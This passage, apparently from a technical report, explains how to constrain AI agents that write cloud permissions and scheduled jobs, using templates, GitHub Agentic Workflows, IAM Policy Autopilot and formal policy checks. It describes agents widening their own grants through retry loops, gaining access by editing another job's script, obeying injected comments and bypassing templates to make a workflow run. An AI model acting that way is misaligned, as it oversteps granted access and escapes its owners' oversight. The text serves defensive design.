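Microsoft (2026) describes how access grows in a similar situation. A team gives an agent read access because the agent only has to find problems. Later the team asks it to fix them as well, grants it broader access than intended and rarely reviews that access afterwards.

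An agent can't work out what to fix from a "permission denied" error alone. If someone has removed the backup's write permission by mistake, the agent should restore it. But the same error appears if a faulty edit makes the backup script try to delete `orders-live`. In that case the refusal has protected the shop's orders, and the agent should leave the grant alone and report the script. To tell the two cases apart, the agent has to know what the job needs, and the AuthBench results suggest that models often judge this badly.

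AC4A offers four ways to handle a refusal. In Ask mode, the agent requests the permission from the user. In Skip mode, it suggests a way around the blocked resource or asks how to proceed. In Infer mode, a model works out which permission is missing and waits for approval. In YOLO mode, the system grants whatever the model infers, and the agent retries until the action succeeds. This is the same repair loop that tends to widen grants, but with no outside check to stop it. Sharma and Grossman call this mode "not secure at all" apart from its log.

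Infer mode suits the repair agent best, but the shop could lose that night's backup while the agent waits for approval at 3:30 a.m. The owner could therefore approve a short list of repairs in advance, such as restoring the backup's permission to write to `orders-backup` for 24 hours. The agent would make these repairs under the boundary and tell the owner in the morning. Every other change would wait for a person. Under elastic least privilege, repeated requests would also use up more of the budget: in the simulated attack, h rose from 1.16 for the first private repository to 2.97 for the eighth. Requests that exceeded the budget reached the owner as a single query covering 22 repositories, which is easier to recognise as suspicious than 22 separate prompts.

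The repair agent also shouldn't be able to edit the jobs whose grants it repairs. Otherwise it could give the backup job permission to read invoices, then change the job's script to read them, gaining that access itself. It must not be able to edit its own grant either. If the repair agent itself gets a "permission denied" error, it should report the error to the owner and stop.

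## Templates: letting the agent fill in blanks

Access limits reduce the damage an agent's mistakes can do, but the agent can still get any line of a configuration wrong. The shop's owner could instead have someone write the backup job once and check it carefully, leaving the agent only a few values to fill in.

### What makes a template different

A validated template is a configuration that people have written and checked in advance, except for a few blanks. Each blank has a type, the set of values it may hold. A validator rejects any value outside that set, and a second program inserts the accepted values into the fixed text.

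With a template, the agent can't write `storage:*` because no blank accepts it. Other ways of guiding an agent leave it free to write any line. If the owner shows the agent a good backup job and asks for another like it, the agent may still grant broader access than the example does. An agent might not follow a style rule such as "Never use a wildcard in a grant", just as agents failed to comply with most explicit requests about logging. A check made afterwards, such as a rule scanner, catches only the mistakes on its list.

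A template reduces the number of configurations an agent can produce. The 318 storage permissions in the shop's three stores can form 2^318 different grants, a number with 96 digits. Nobody can check all of those in advance, so someone has to check each new grant in full. With a template, people check the fixed part once, and again whenever it changes. For each new job, they check only the blanks.

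### The backup with four blanks

Suppose the shop also has a warehouse in Los Angeles and copies three kinds of record each night. The agent fills in this form:

```
template:     nightly-copy
local_time:   03:30             # 03:00 to 23:59
time_zone:    America/New_York  # or America/Los_Angeles
source:       orders            # or refunds, customers
destination:  orders-backup     # or accounts-archive
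```

A compiler, here a program that turns the form into working settings, writes everything else. It produces a cron line with a named time zone, the six-line script that notifies finance of failures, and a grant to write to the chosen destination, limited to files whose names start with the source. A program can test all 15,120 combinations the form allows. They produce only six different grants, which a person can read in a few minutes.

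The agent no longer writes the lines where it made its three original errors, so it can't set the start time in UTC, grant every storage action or let a failed export count as a success. The form also rejects the 2:30 a.m. start that the owner asked for, because that time doesn't exist on one night of the year. The agent might then enter 3:30 without asking, so the owner should see the completed form before the job starts.

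The agent can still choose a valid value that is wrong. If it enters `accounts-archive` as the destination, the copies go to a store that the shop's outside accountants may be able to read, and the owner won't find them in the backup store. If it picks Los Angeles as the time zone, the backup starts at 6:30 a.m. New York time, and an order placed in New York at 1:00 a.m. on Tuesday goes into Monday's file.

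Narrower types can remove some of these errors. For example, the template's author could allow `orders` to go only to `orders-backup`. But each such rule moves a decision from the agent to the author, and if no choices are left, the author has written the whole job.

The form limits the agent only if the agent has no other way to create a job. The compiler should therefore run under its own account, and the agent should have no permission to edit cron files or grants. The agent then doesn't need to hold the permissions its jobs receive, which the subset rule would require.

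### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows is a large system of this kind. It runs AI agents on a schedule or in response to events in a software project, such as a new bug report. Each workflow is a text file with a header of settings and a body of instructions in ordinary language.

Suppose the shop keeps its scripts on GitHub and wants an agent to look for problems in them each morning. The header could read:

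```
on:
  schedule: daily around 9am utc-5
permissions:
  contents: read
safe-outputs:
  create-issue:
    max: 1
```

This agent can read the project's files and propose one issue, GitHub's term for a report or task that people can discuss. The header can also set which AI model runs, which tools it has and which websites it may reach. A compiler checks the header and turns it into a longer "lock file", which then runs. According to GitHub, the lock file fixes the version of each component it uses and contains the permissions and safeguards, so a reviewer can see exactly what will run.

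The compiler also turns schedule phrases into cron expressions. For "daily around 9am", it picks a time within an hour of 9:00, calculated from the file's name and location. This keeps a workflow's start time the same every day and spreads out different workflows so that they don't overload GitHub's servers. GitHub's draft *Fuzzy Schedule Time Syntax Specification* requires the compiler to reject phrases such as "daily around 25:00" and "weekly on mondey", and to suggest a correction for the second. The draft also forbids the compiler from replacing a faulty phrase with a default schedule.

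A valid phrase can still give the wrong time. The phrases accept fixed offsets from UTC but not named time zones, so in summer the shop's agent could start as much as two hours after 9:00. GitHub's *Schedule Syntax* allows a named zone only with an ordinary cron expression. It describes a conversion to UTC that handles daylight saving automatically, but no single UTC time matches 9:00 in New York all year. A team should therefore check the compiled file.

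The limits on writing are stricter. By default the agent can only read. When it wants to open an issue or propose a code change, it records the request in a file, and a separate job carries it out after the agent has finished. Between those two steps, according to GitHub's *Under the hood*, a program discards kinds of request that the header doesn't list, enforces the maximum number of requests, and removes secrets and unwanted links from the text. The job that opens issues has permission to write issues but not code.

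This separation matters because an agent may read text that an attacker has written. A comment in a project could contain instructions to open a thousand issues, and the agent might obey. With the header above, the second job would still open only one, but that issue could contain false or harmful advice. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) lists this as a remaining risk, because an agent can produce plausible but inappropriate content while staying within every configured limit.

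### What the instructions leave open

The header limits what the agent can do, but no type restricts the body, which determines what the agent tries to do. The shop's instructions could be to report only spelling mistakes, or to describe every script as safe, and either version would compile.

A change to the file's header takes effect only after someone compiles the file again, but a change to the body applies on the next run without compiling, according to GitHub. Anyone who can edit the file, including another agent, can therefore give the scheduled agent a new task without changing the lock file, and a team that reviews only lock files would miss it.

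Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026), in *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, examined 1,248 of these files from 276 projects. The headers had a median of 58 lines and a mean of 87, and the longest had 1,237. The bodies had a median of 104 lines and about 557 words. These headers are much longer than the shop's form with four blanks, and many of their settings affect one another. They resemble a restricted language more than a form, so someone still has to read even a valid header carefully.

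Some rules appear in both the header and the body. In a Microsoft project, the body included an instruction for an agent to post at most one comment, and the header set the same maximum. The agent might not follow the instruction, but a separate job enforces the header setting. Khelifi and colleagues recommend using the header for firm limits and the body for explanations and conditions that no setting can express, such as when to ask a specialist.

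They also labelled the instructions in 288 of the files. Only 9.4% told the agent how to treat instructions hidden in the material it reads, and 38.2% set limits on time, cost or the number of attempts. These figures don't show how many workflows lack protection, because the researchers labelled only the body of each file, and a header can restrict the agent without the body mentioning it.

### Deriving a grant from program code

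The shop's template can supply the grant itself because every job does the same thing. When programs differ, a generator can apply fixed rules to each program's code to produce a grant. AWS's IAM Policy Autopilot does this for programs in Python, Java, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. *IAM Policy Autopilot* (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool's three steps.

First, the tool finds the program's calls to AWS services. A call's name may not identify the service, since 1,257 of AWS's 14,283 operation names belong to more than one service. For example, two services have a `PutObject` operation, but only the storage service S3 takes values named `Bucket` and `Key`, so in Python the tool uses those names to tell the services apart.

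Second, the tool looks up the permissions that each call needs. It also adds permissions for calls that one service makes to another on the program's behalf. For example, a program that uploads a file to an encrypted store needs permission to generate an encryption key, even though its code contains no call to generate one. The tool repeats this search until it finds no further calls.

Third, it writes the policy and records the line of code or chain of calls behind each permission. The same code always gives the same policy, as long as AWS's reference data hasn't changed.

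Filieri and colleagues, who work at AWS, tested the tool on ten small programs, each written in four languages. Its policies were sufficient for nine of the ten. Policies from Claude Opus 4.6 worked in 19% to 90% of trials, depending on the prompt and on how much irrelevant material the model received. The model's policies were tighter, however:

| Source of the policy | Average number of actions, compared with the minimum |
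|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.4 to 1.5 times |
| IAM Policy Autopilot | 2.2 to 4.4 times, depending on the language |
| AWS's ready-made policies | 51 times |

The researchers then tried 12 parts of a working chatbot. The tool's policies worked for 11 of them, and the developers' own policies contained 1.6 times as many actions in total as the tool's. The model also succeeded in every trial for 11 parts when its prompt told it to use wildcards for unknown names, but its policies had 1.4 times as many actions as the tool's. With a plain prompt, it succeeded in every trial for only one part. The tool's clearest advantage is therefore consistency, since a well-prompted model can do about as well.

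The tool misses several things:

- **Resource names.** It can't tell which store a program uses if the name comes from a variable or a settings file, so it writes a wildcard.
- **Wrapped calls.** It doesn't recognise calls that go through another library. This caused the one failure in the chatbot.
- **Unlisted connections.** AWS experts compile the list of calls between services by hand, and a missing entry caused the failure among the small programs.
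- **Calls chosen at run time.** If a program picks an operation's name while it runs, the code doesn't show which permission it needs.
- **Most conditions.** The tool can't know that a job should run only from the backup server or only until April.

For a program that uploads one file to an encrypted store, the tool's policy allows six upload-related actions on files in every store. If the shop rewrote its backup in Python and used this policy, the job couldn't delete `orders-live`, but it could overwrite files there. The template's `destination` blank could supply the store name that the generator lacks. Similarly, AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot adds Java support and Terraform-aware policy generation* (2026) announced that the tool can now use Terraform files to write less permissive policies.

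A coding assistant can also undo the consistency that fixed rules provide if it calls the tool and then edits the policy before use, for instance by adding the names of particular data stores. AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot* warns that such changes come from the assistant's own interpretation of the code and that someone should review them. If the owner wants to keep that consistency, the compiler should take the policy directly from the tool.

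### A flaw in every copy

A mistake in a template's fixed part affects every job made from it, while a mistake in a job the agent writes separately may affect only that job.

GitHub's schedule phrases appear to contain an error. According to the draft specification, "bi-weekly" means once every 14 days, and the compiler turns it into a cron expression such as `43 5 */14 * *`. But cron restarts its steps each month, so this job runs on the 1st, 15th and 29th. In 2027 it would run 35 times instead of 26. An agent using this schedule to send suppliers a fortnightly statement would send one on 29 January and another three days later. The specification's tests for this phrase check the notation and the time of day, but not the gap between runs.

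Checking the blanks doesn't help if the validator shares the template's mistake, as happened at the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024. CrowdStrike's sensor runs deep inside Windows, and the company's engineers fill in templates so that it can detect new kinds of attack without changes to its code. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the templates are part of the sensor, and that a validator checks the completed copies before they reach customers as configuration files.

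In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a template with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first four completed copies all had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked for the missing value.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more filled-in copies of the template, one of which had a specific entry in field 21. The validator approved it because the template's definition listed 21 fields. The sensor then tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, it had by then affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, by Microsoft's count, and disrupted organisations including hospitals and airlines.

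The validator had checked the copy against a description of the sensor, not the sensor itself. CrowdStrike had tested the template on real systems in March, but with a different copy. In July it relied on that test, the validator and the success of earlier copies. Engineers had filled in the template, but the same copy would also have passed the validator if an AI agent had written it.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) lists the fixes. The company now checks that the number of fields matches the number of values when it builds the sensor, and the sensor checks that a value exists before reading it. Tests use a non-wildcard value in every field. CrowdStrike also tests each new filled-in template separately and releases it to a small group of machines before the rest. Customers can choose when to receive it.

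The shop could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the compiler ignores the `time_zone` blank and always uses New York. Jobs for New York would start on time, but the first job for Los Angeles would pass the validator and start three hours early. The owner can find such faults by compiling at least one test job for each permitted value and checking when it starts and where its file goes.

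Central templates also make repairs easier. If a thousand jobs refer to one template, its author can correct a flaw once and recompile them all. If an agent wrote the jobs separately, someone would have to find and correct each version of the mistake. The author should still try the new template on a few jobs first, because a bad repair would affect every job that uses it.

### Unusual jobs and ways around the template

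Templates suit common jobs, but some requests won't fit. The shop's form can't describe a backup that runs only after a stocktake, and GitHub's phrases don't include "monthly". Adding a blank for every exception would eventually turn the form back into a general language, with as many possible mistakes as before. A better approach is to send unusual requests to a person and keep a record of them. If the same request keeps coming up, the shop can write a second template for it.

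Users may also bypass a template that gets in their way. GitHub lets them write ordinary cron expressions, give an agent direct write permission, or add custom jobs. It warns that the limits on declared outputs don't apply to the last two. An agent that meets an error could do the same if it is told only to make the workflow run.

Teams sometimes have good reasons to bypass GitHub's schedule phrases. A team that needs a job to start at 9:00 New York time all year has to use cron, because the phrases don't support named time zones. The compiler may warn about the fixed start time, but only because many jobs starting together strain the servers. Adding named time zones to the phrases would remove this reason to bypass them.

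For other cases, the owner can still allow free-form settings, but not from the agent. The agent's account could only submit forms, and a person would have to approve any setting written by hand. Free-form settings would then be rare enough to review closely.

### When templates age

A template that is correct when its author checks it can be wrong a year later. The shop's script stops an export after ten minutes. If the business grows and the export starts taking eleven minutes, every backup made from the template will fail, even though nobody has changed a line. Finance would still receive an alert each night.

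In the study by Khelifi and colleagues, 78.2% of the 348 GitHub files with at least four months between their first and last recorded changes had an update in the fourth month. This selection favours files that people were maintaining, so the share among all workflows may be much lower. By the fourth month, 71.7% of the changes affected only the header. Khelifi and colleagues suggest that settings such as schedules and permissions may need adjustment even when the task stays the same.

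Of 365 projects, 108 (29.6%) used a workflow file from another project at least once. If the file's maintainer adds a permission or changes the instructions, the projects that use it can pick up the change when they next compile, possibly without their own maintainers noticing.

Khelifi and colleagues therefore advise developers to treat a borrowed workflow like any other outside software. They can pin the exact version they use and, before compiling a newer one, check whether it changes the agent's permissions, tools, costs or outputs. Pinning a version protects a project from unwanted changes but also keeps old flaws. If GitHub corrected its "bi-weekly" phrase, a workflow that nobody recompiled would still run on the 29th and the 1st.

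## Validation and formal checks: well formed, compliant and as intended

When a job does not fit a template, the agent may have to write the settings line by line, and they need checking before they take effect. Programs can do much of the checking, but a setting that passes one check can still be wrong in ways that check doesn't cover.

### Four claims about one grant

Suppose the shop's owner sets up two checks for grants. A validator tests whether a grant is well formed and uses actions and stores that exist. A rule scanner compares it with a list of known bad settings, including `storage:*` and a resource that is only an asterisk. The scanner rejects the agent's original grant because of `storage:*`, so the agent replaces the wildcard with four actions that sound useful for a backup:

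```
who:       nightly-backup
actions:   storage:PutFile, storage:ReadFile,
           storage:ListFiles, storage:DeleteFile
resource:  orders-*
```

The new grant passes both checks, but the backup job can still delete the shop's live orders.

| Claim | What can test it | True of this grant? |
|---|---|---|
| It is well formed | A validator | Yes |
| It breaks no listed rule | A rule scanner | Yes |
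| It never allows anyone to delete a file in `orders-live` | A formal check | No |
| It does what the owner wanted | Someone who knows what the owner wanted | No |

A formal check either proves mathematically that a configuration has a stated property for every possible request, or finds a request that breaks the property. The intent gap is the difference between what a configuration does and what the person who asked for it wanted.

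A grant can pass the validator, the scanner and the formal check and still have an intent gap. If the agent allowed only `storage:PutFile` in `orders-invoices`, nobody could use the grant to delete an order, but the backup's upload to `orders-backup` would fail. *Using a Feedback Loop for LLM-based Infrastructure as Code Generation* (Palavalli and Santolucito, 2024) gives the extreme case of an empty file, which is always valid but isn't what the user wants. A grant that allows nothing likewise satisfies every prohibition.

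### Well-formed scripts that break rules

Models have become good at writing well-formed configuration, especially when they can retry after seeing error messages. *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code* (Hase, Wang and colleagues at Mitsubishi Electric, 2026) tested 11 models on 458 requests for Terraform scripts. OpenTofu, a tool compatible with Terraform, validated each script. If it found errors, the model received them and tried again, for up to five attempts in total. The researchers then ran Checkov, a rule scanner, with its default rules.

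Some recent models wrote well-formed scripts 80% to 90% of the time, even on complex tasks. But each script typically broke about five to fifteen of Checkov's rules. Checkov rated about 70% of these violations as low-severity or informational, and none as critical. The rest could still matter, since GPT-5-mini's scripts had 343 high-severity violations in total.

CodeLlama's scripts had the fewest violations in total (2,227) and GPT-5-mini's the most (3,925), but a lower count does not always mean a safer model. Models that put more components into their scripts tended to break more rules, and Checkov could not assess scripts that it failed to parse.

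The models received OpenTofu's errors but not Checkov's findings. The study therefore shows that fixing the form of a script does not remove rule violations, but leaves open whether models could fix violations they were told about. Hase and colleagues suggest giving models Checkov's findings too, but warn that each retry could introduce new errors.

Earlier work gives some reason for that warning. Palavalli and Santolucito sent 165 cloud templates written by GPT-4o through ten rounds of checking and repair. The number of errors fell for about five rounds and then levelled off, because some repairs created new errors.

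Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, also deployed the generated templates on AWS. On the first attempt, 30.2% of Claude 3.5's templates deployed successfully. With up to 25 rounds of feedback, including some from people, this rose to 98%. But only 25.2% of templates in the study matched the user's intent, and 8.4% passed the security rules. The intent figure may be too low because Zhang and colleagues compared each template with a reference, and a user might accept a different design.

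Hase and colleagues may have overestimated how well the scripts met the intent of each request. They asked GPT-5.1 to rate this, and it gave most scripts from the newer OpenAI models the top score. GPT-5.1 is also an OpenAI model, so its ratings may have favoured those models.

These models are all old, and newer ones probably need fewer rounds. But a repair loop can fix only the problems its checks report. In the shop, the scanner reported `storage:*`, and the agent removed only that permission.

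### How a formal check works

A formal check of a grant compares two policies. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues explain in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* that Zelkova, AWS's policy checker, works this way.

The first step is to translate the new policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. A request to the shop's storage has a sender `p`, an action `a` and a resource `r`, so the agent's second grant becomes:

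```
New:  p = "nightly-backup"
      and (a = PutFile or a = ReadFile or a = ListFiles or a = DeleteFile)
      and r starts with "orders-"
```

If a policy has several rules, the formula joins the "allow" rules with "or" and adds "and not" before each "deny" rule, because a denial overrides any permission.

The second step is to state the property as another policy, the reference. The owner wants no one to delete live orders, so the reference allows everything else:

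```
Reference:  not (a = DeleteFile and r starts with "orders-live/")
```

The third step is to look for a request that the new policy allows and the reference forbids. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, receives the formula "New and not Reference". For the agent's grant it might return:

```
p = "nightly-backup",  a = DeleteFile,  r = "orders-live/x"
```

The backup job is allowed to delete an object in the live orders store. The agent or the owner can now work on blocking that specific request.

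Suppose the agent changes the resource to `orders-backup/*`. To break the property, `r` would have to start with both "orders-backup/" and "orders-live/", which is impossible. The solver finds no such request, which proves that the new policy is no wider than the reference. Unlike a test, the proof covers every possible file name, not only those someone thought to try. AWS similarly argues for its Cedar tools that sample questions such as "Can Alice view this document?" catch only the obvious problems.

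The narrower grant still allows the backup job to delete old backups, because the reference does not forbid it. If the owner instead used the correct narrow grant as the reference, the solver would immediately find a forbidden request, such as reading or deleting a backup.

The previous version of a policy can also serve as the reference. When an agent edits a grant to fix a "permission denied" error, comparing the new version with the old one shows whether the edit allows anything new. This check doesn't require anyone to write a property first, but it can't show whether the old version was right.

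### Zelkova, Access Analyzer and Cedar

AWS policies can contain conditions that are easy to misread. In an example from Backes and colleagues, a message queue accepts messages only if the request names one particular source. Adding the prefix `ForAllValues` changes the condition to "if the request names a source, it must be this one". Anyone can then send a message by naming no source. A scanner that only checks whether a condition is present would accept both versions, but Zelkova correctly identifies the second as open to everyone.

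*Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning*, a paper from Amazon, says that tools that look for patterns in policies, as rule scanners do, are prone to both false alarms and missed problems.

Comparing policies can be very slow because wildcards allow complicated patterns, but Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen queries within 160 milliseconds. It runs several solvers at once and uses the first answer. If they run out of time, or if a policy contains something Zelkova cannot handle, it returns "unknown". An automatic gate should treat this result as a failure and refer the policy to a person, because the check has not proved anything about it.

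Zelkova, as Backes and colleagues described it in 2018, could determine that one policy was more permissive than another but did not show the user a request that proved it. Such a request would be much more useful to an agent repairing a policy than the verdict alone.

A related AWS service, IAM Access Analyzer, can help an owner who has not specified a property to check. According to *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, it summarises a policy as a short set of statements about who has access to a resource, which the owner can review for unexpected access. AWS also offers checks for public access and for access that a policy should not grant, and lets owners examine changes to storage permissions before they take effect.

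Cedar's designers made formal checking easier by limiting what the language can express. According to *Cedar* (2024), its translation into formulas is sound, complete and decidable, which means that a proof can be trusted, a reported problem is real, and a program can always find the answer. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes using the translation to prove that two sets of policies allow the same requests. This is useful when an agent has only been asked to tidy a policy, because any difference in which requests are allowed is then a mistake.

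A proof covers only the policies that the solver receives. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* notes that some risks, such as ways of gaining further access, depend on connections between resources in different services. If the shop's backup job could edit the script of another job that is allowed to delete orders, checking only the backup job's permissions would not reveal that it could delete orders through that script.

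### Checking schedules and failure paths

A schedule is easier to check than a grant because a program can list its start times. For the backup, the owner could require exactly one start on each calendar date in New York time.

A year can begin on any of seven weekdays and may or may not have a leap day, so only 14 calendars are possible. New York's clocks change on fixed Sundays of the month, so these 14 calendars cover every future year unless the rules change. The program can check them all in moments, without a solver.

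The same approach would expose the problem with GitHub's "bi-weekly" phrase. A check for "14 days between starts" would fail because the starts on 29 January and 1 February are only three days apart. The result is reliable only if the program treats skipped and repeated hours as the real scheduler does, and cronie's manual pages are inconsistent about how it treats them.

The failure path is harder to check because the backup script is an ordinary program, which can contain loops and call other programs. No method can decide for every script whether it will reach its alert. Cedar avoids this problem by restricting its language.

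Still, the shop's six-line script can go wrong in only a few places. The export can fail, the file can be too short, both uploads can fail, or the success signal can fail. The owner can replace each command in turn with one that always fails and check whether finance gets an email. If only the first upload fails, the retry should succeed and finance should get no email. Yuan and colleagues found that simple tests could have exposed many severe failures, which suggests that these tests are worth running.

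These tests cover the script's branches, but they can't show that the real commands return an error when they fail. If the export copies half the orders and exits with status zero, only a comparison with the database will reveal the error.

### Stating the property before writing the policy

Formal checks can also guide a model as it writes. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets a floor and a ceiling for a policy before the model writes it. The floor is the set of requests that the policy must allow, which rules out a policy that allows nothing. The ceiling is the most that the policy may allow. For the backup, the floor could be writing the day's file to `orders-backup`, and the ceiling could be writing order files there and nothing else.

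A model first turns each requirement into a small logical condition linked to its source sentence. A person or another model reviews and approves each condition. A program then combines the conditions into floors and ceilings, so nobody has to write those directly.

The model then writes a policy, and Cedar's solver checks it. If the policy allows too much, the model receives the offending request and an instruction to tighten the policy. If it allows too little, the model receives an instruction to loosen it. The model cannot change the floors or ceilings.

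In a test of 100 tasks, GPT-5.5 met the target in 85 when it had one attempt and no feedback. With repeated attempts and the checker's ordinary output, it succeeded in 94. When the feedback also included instructions on which way to change the policy, it succeeded in all 100.

A policy can pass its floor and ceiling checks and still be wrong. The researchers also tested AutoCedar on 200 cases in which they knew the correct policy. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the correct one in 178 cases (89.0%), compared with 132 (66.0%) when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three AutoCedar runs did not finish, and the other 19 produced wrong policies that had passed their own floors and ceilings. In 16 of those 19, the floor required access that the correct policy denied.

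AutoCedar therefore moves the intent gap from the policy to the conditions it is checked against. This can help, because a person may find it easier to judge one small condition than a whole policy. But if the person approves a mistaken condition, the policy is then checked against that mistake. In the paper's example, a musician wants her band to be able to download an album. A condition that tests only for the role "band member" would let members of any band download it, and no later check would detect the error. Vatsa and colleagues did not test how well people review these conditions.

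AutoCedar is available as a plugin for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. AWS's AgentCore policy service, which turns plain-English rules into Cedar, also uses Cedar's validator and solver. But according to Vatsa and colleagues, the service checks for general faults, such as conflicts between rules, and doesn't compare the policy with a reviewed target for each requirement. They also describe a feature of Kiro, AWS's coding tool, that formalises requirements to reveal ambiguities but doesn't write a policy.

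General checks of this kind can fail to detect that the model left out a prohibition, since the remaining rules may be valid and free of conflicts. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found that a model writing directly in Rego, another policy language, got fewer than one in six of 372 policies fully right. Mostly, it failed to produce a policy. Among the policies it did produce, only 3 of the 8 that needed "deny" rules had a complete set, compared with 7 of 8 for a system that divided the work into steps.

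Eight policies are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result is consistent with Gupta's list of common mistakes, which includes lost denials. The list also includes invented attributes, but none appeared in the 77 policies the study compared.

### When tests and policy share a source

Many software projects have no written statement of who should have access to what. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to recover these rules from 228 public projects that use the policy languages Cedar, Rego or OpenFGA. Their system, also called Reparo, collects relevant passages from a project's code, comments and documentation. A model uses these passages to write a policy without seeing the developers' own policy. The language's validator then checks the new policy, and the model repairs any errors.

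The repairs depended on the validator's error messages. In a trial with 51 invalid policies or policy statements, the model fixed 49 when it saw these messages, but none when it saw three correct policies from other projects instead.

A model from a different company then reads the same passages and writes tests. Each test pairs a request with the decision that the passages support, such as "William may view the book he published: allow". Reparo runs the tests against the policy and measures how often the policy's decisions match the expected ones.

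| Language | Developers' policies that failed validation | Reparo's policies that were valid after repair | Agreement with the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 40.6% | 100% | 98.2–99.6% |
| Cedar | 55.7% | 99.1–100% | 82.0–86.5% |
| Rego | 52.7% | 99.0–100% | 76.3–80.2% |

The failure rates for developers' policies are less alarming than they look because they count individual statements, policies or models, so a few large projects can strongly affect them. Some failures are also trivial. For example, one popular monitoring platform's policy files became valid once the researchers added a small configuration file. Even so, Mostofa and colleagues could not treat the developers' policies as the correct answers.

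Agreement depended largely on how complicated the decisions were. In OpenFGA, 81.9% of the tests involved at most one condition, while in Cedar and Rego more than a third involved six or more. In all three languages, nearly all the policies were valid, so validity is weak evidence that a policy makes the right decisions.

Agreement doesn't prove the policy correct either, because the policy and the tests come from the same passages. Suppose an old comment in the shop's code says "the backup job manages all order stores". One model could read this and write a policy that allows the job to delete live orders, and another could write a test that expects the deletion to succeed. The policy would pass even if the models came from different companies, because the mistake is in the comment.

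Such cases are hard to judge. In one photo-sharing project, the developers' policy let one named user view a particular album, while Reparo's policy let any logged-in user view it. Reparo's policy passed every test. Mostofa and colleagues regard the change as a sensible generalisation, and the album's name does include the word "public". But if the developers meant to give only that user access, Reparo's policy and the tests are both wrong.

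Two further checks have the same weakness. People reviewed 390 of the tests and judged 91.5% to 96.9% of them correct, depending on the language, but they too relied on the collected passages. Reparo also rechecks a test when it disagrees with the policy, but this recheck isn't triggered if the test and the policy are wrong in the same way.

The tests also miss parts of each policy. Tests from one model covered between 51.3% and 78.1% of a policy's rules, relations or lines. Combining the tests from two models raised this to between 70.6% and 82.7%.

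Reparo is still a cheap way to find problems, at $0.55 to $1.57 per project. For each disagreement, a developer gets a specific request to consider and the lines of evidence behind the expected decision. It would be safer to base the shop's tests on a separate source, such as the owner's answers to a few direct questions like "May the backup job delete a live order?" and "May it read an invoice?"

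### How precise a request has to be

A more precise request can narrow the intent gap before the model writes anything. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) tested this with 47 AWS policies, 40 from user forums and seven they wrote themselves. A software engineer described each policy twice, once loosely in English and once in a structured form. A loose description might say that Alice's requests to read objects in the public bucket should be allowed, while the structured version was closer to `ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/`.

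GPT-4 wrote a policy from each description, and a solver compared it with the original in both directions:

| Does the new policy allow anything the original forbids? | Does the original allow anything the new policy forbids? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent |
| Yes | No | New policy is wider |
| No | Yes | New policy is narrower |
| Yes | Yes | Neither contains the other |

With loose descriptions, most of the new policies allowed some requests they should have denied and denied others they should have allowed (the last row). Most were more precise when the descriptions were structured. The paper gives no exact percentages for these comparisons, and GPT-4 is long out of date.

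The improvement depended on a structured description that was itself close to a policy, written by an engineer who had the correct policy at hand. The shop's owner has no such policy to copy and may not know that "copy the day's orders" doesn't specify whether the job can read the invoices.

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, describe a problem they call the Verifiable Synthesis Paradox. An ordinary program can translate a complete, unambiguous request into a policy, so a model is unnecessary. If the request is ambiguous, there is nothing definite to check the model's policy against.

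Asking another model to judge the policy does not solve the problem. In the same paper, reasoning models correctly predicted whether a policy would allow or deny particular requests only 59.1% to 67.9% of the time. Guessing would have scored about 50%, because half the requests should have been allowed and half denied. A solver or the policy engine can answer such questions exactly.

The researchers' remedy is a tool that describes in readable form what a policy allows. In a user study, it raised participants' accuracy on the hardest task in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93%.

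### A few general prohibitions

Someone must still state the property that a formal check tests, but the property doesn't have to describe the whole policy. For example, "No nightly job may delete live orders" is precise and easy to check, even if nobody has settled what each job should be allowed to do. This weakens the main objection to formal checks, which is that they need someone to specify what is correct, and if the owner could describe every correct grant in full, there would be little left for the agent to do.

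Some companies already rely on broad prohibitions. AWS, for example, can block public access to a customer's stored data with a single setting. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that AWS needed a precise definition of "public" that Zelkova could check without further information from customers. Experts need to state such a property only once for every customer to be able to use it.

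Stedi, a company that stores business data for its customers, requires that its employees' accounts never be able to reach customer data. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a system that checks this with Z3, a solver from Microsoft.

The shop could begin with three prohibitions for nightly jobs:

- No job may delete a file.
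- No job may make a store public.
- No job may change who has access to a store.

These would block most of the harm that the agent's original grant made possible. They apply to any new job, so the owner would not have to write them again. A job that deletes old backups would need an exception, which a person could review closely.

The prohibitions would still let the backup job read customers' invoices, because the list does not mention reading. They would also allow a job that copies the wrong orders or lacks a permission it needs. Prohibitions can limit the damage from a mistake, but they can't show that the job is useful. The owner therefore also needs a test that the backup can write its file, which serves the same purpose as AutoCedar's floor.

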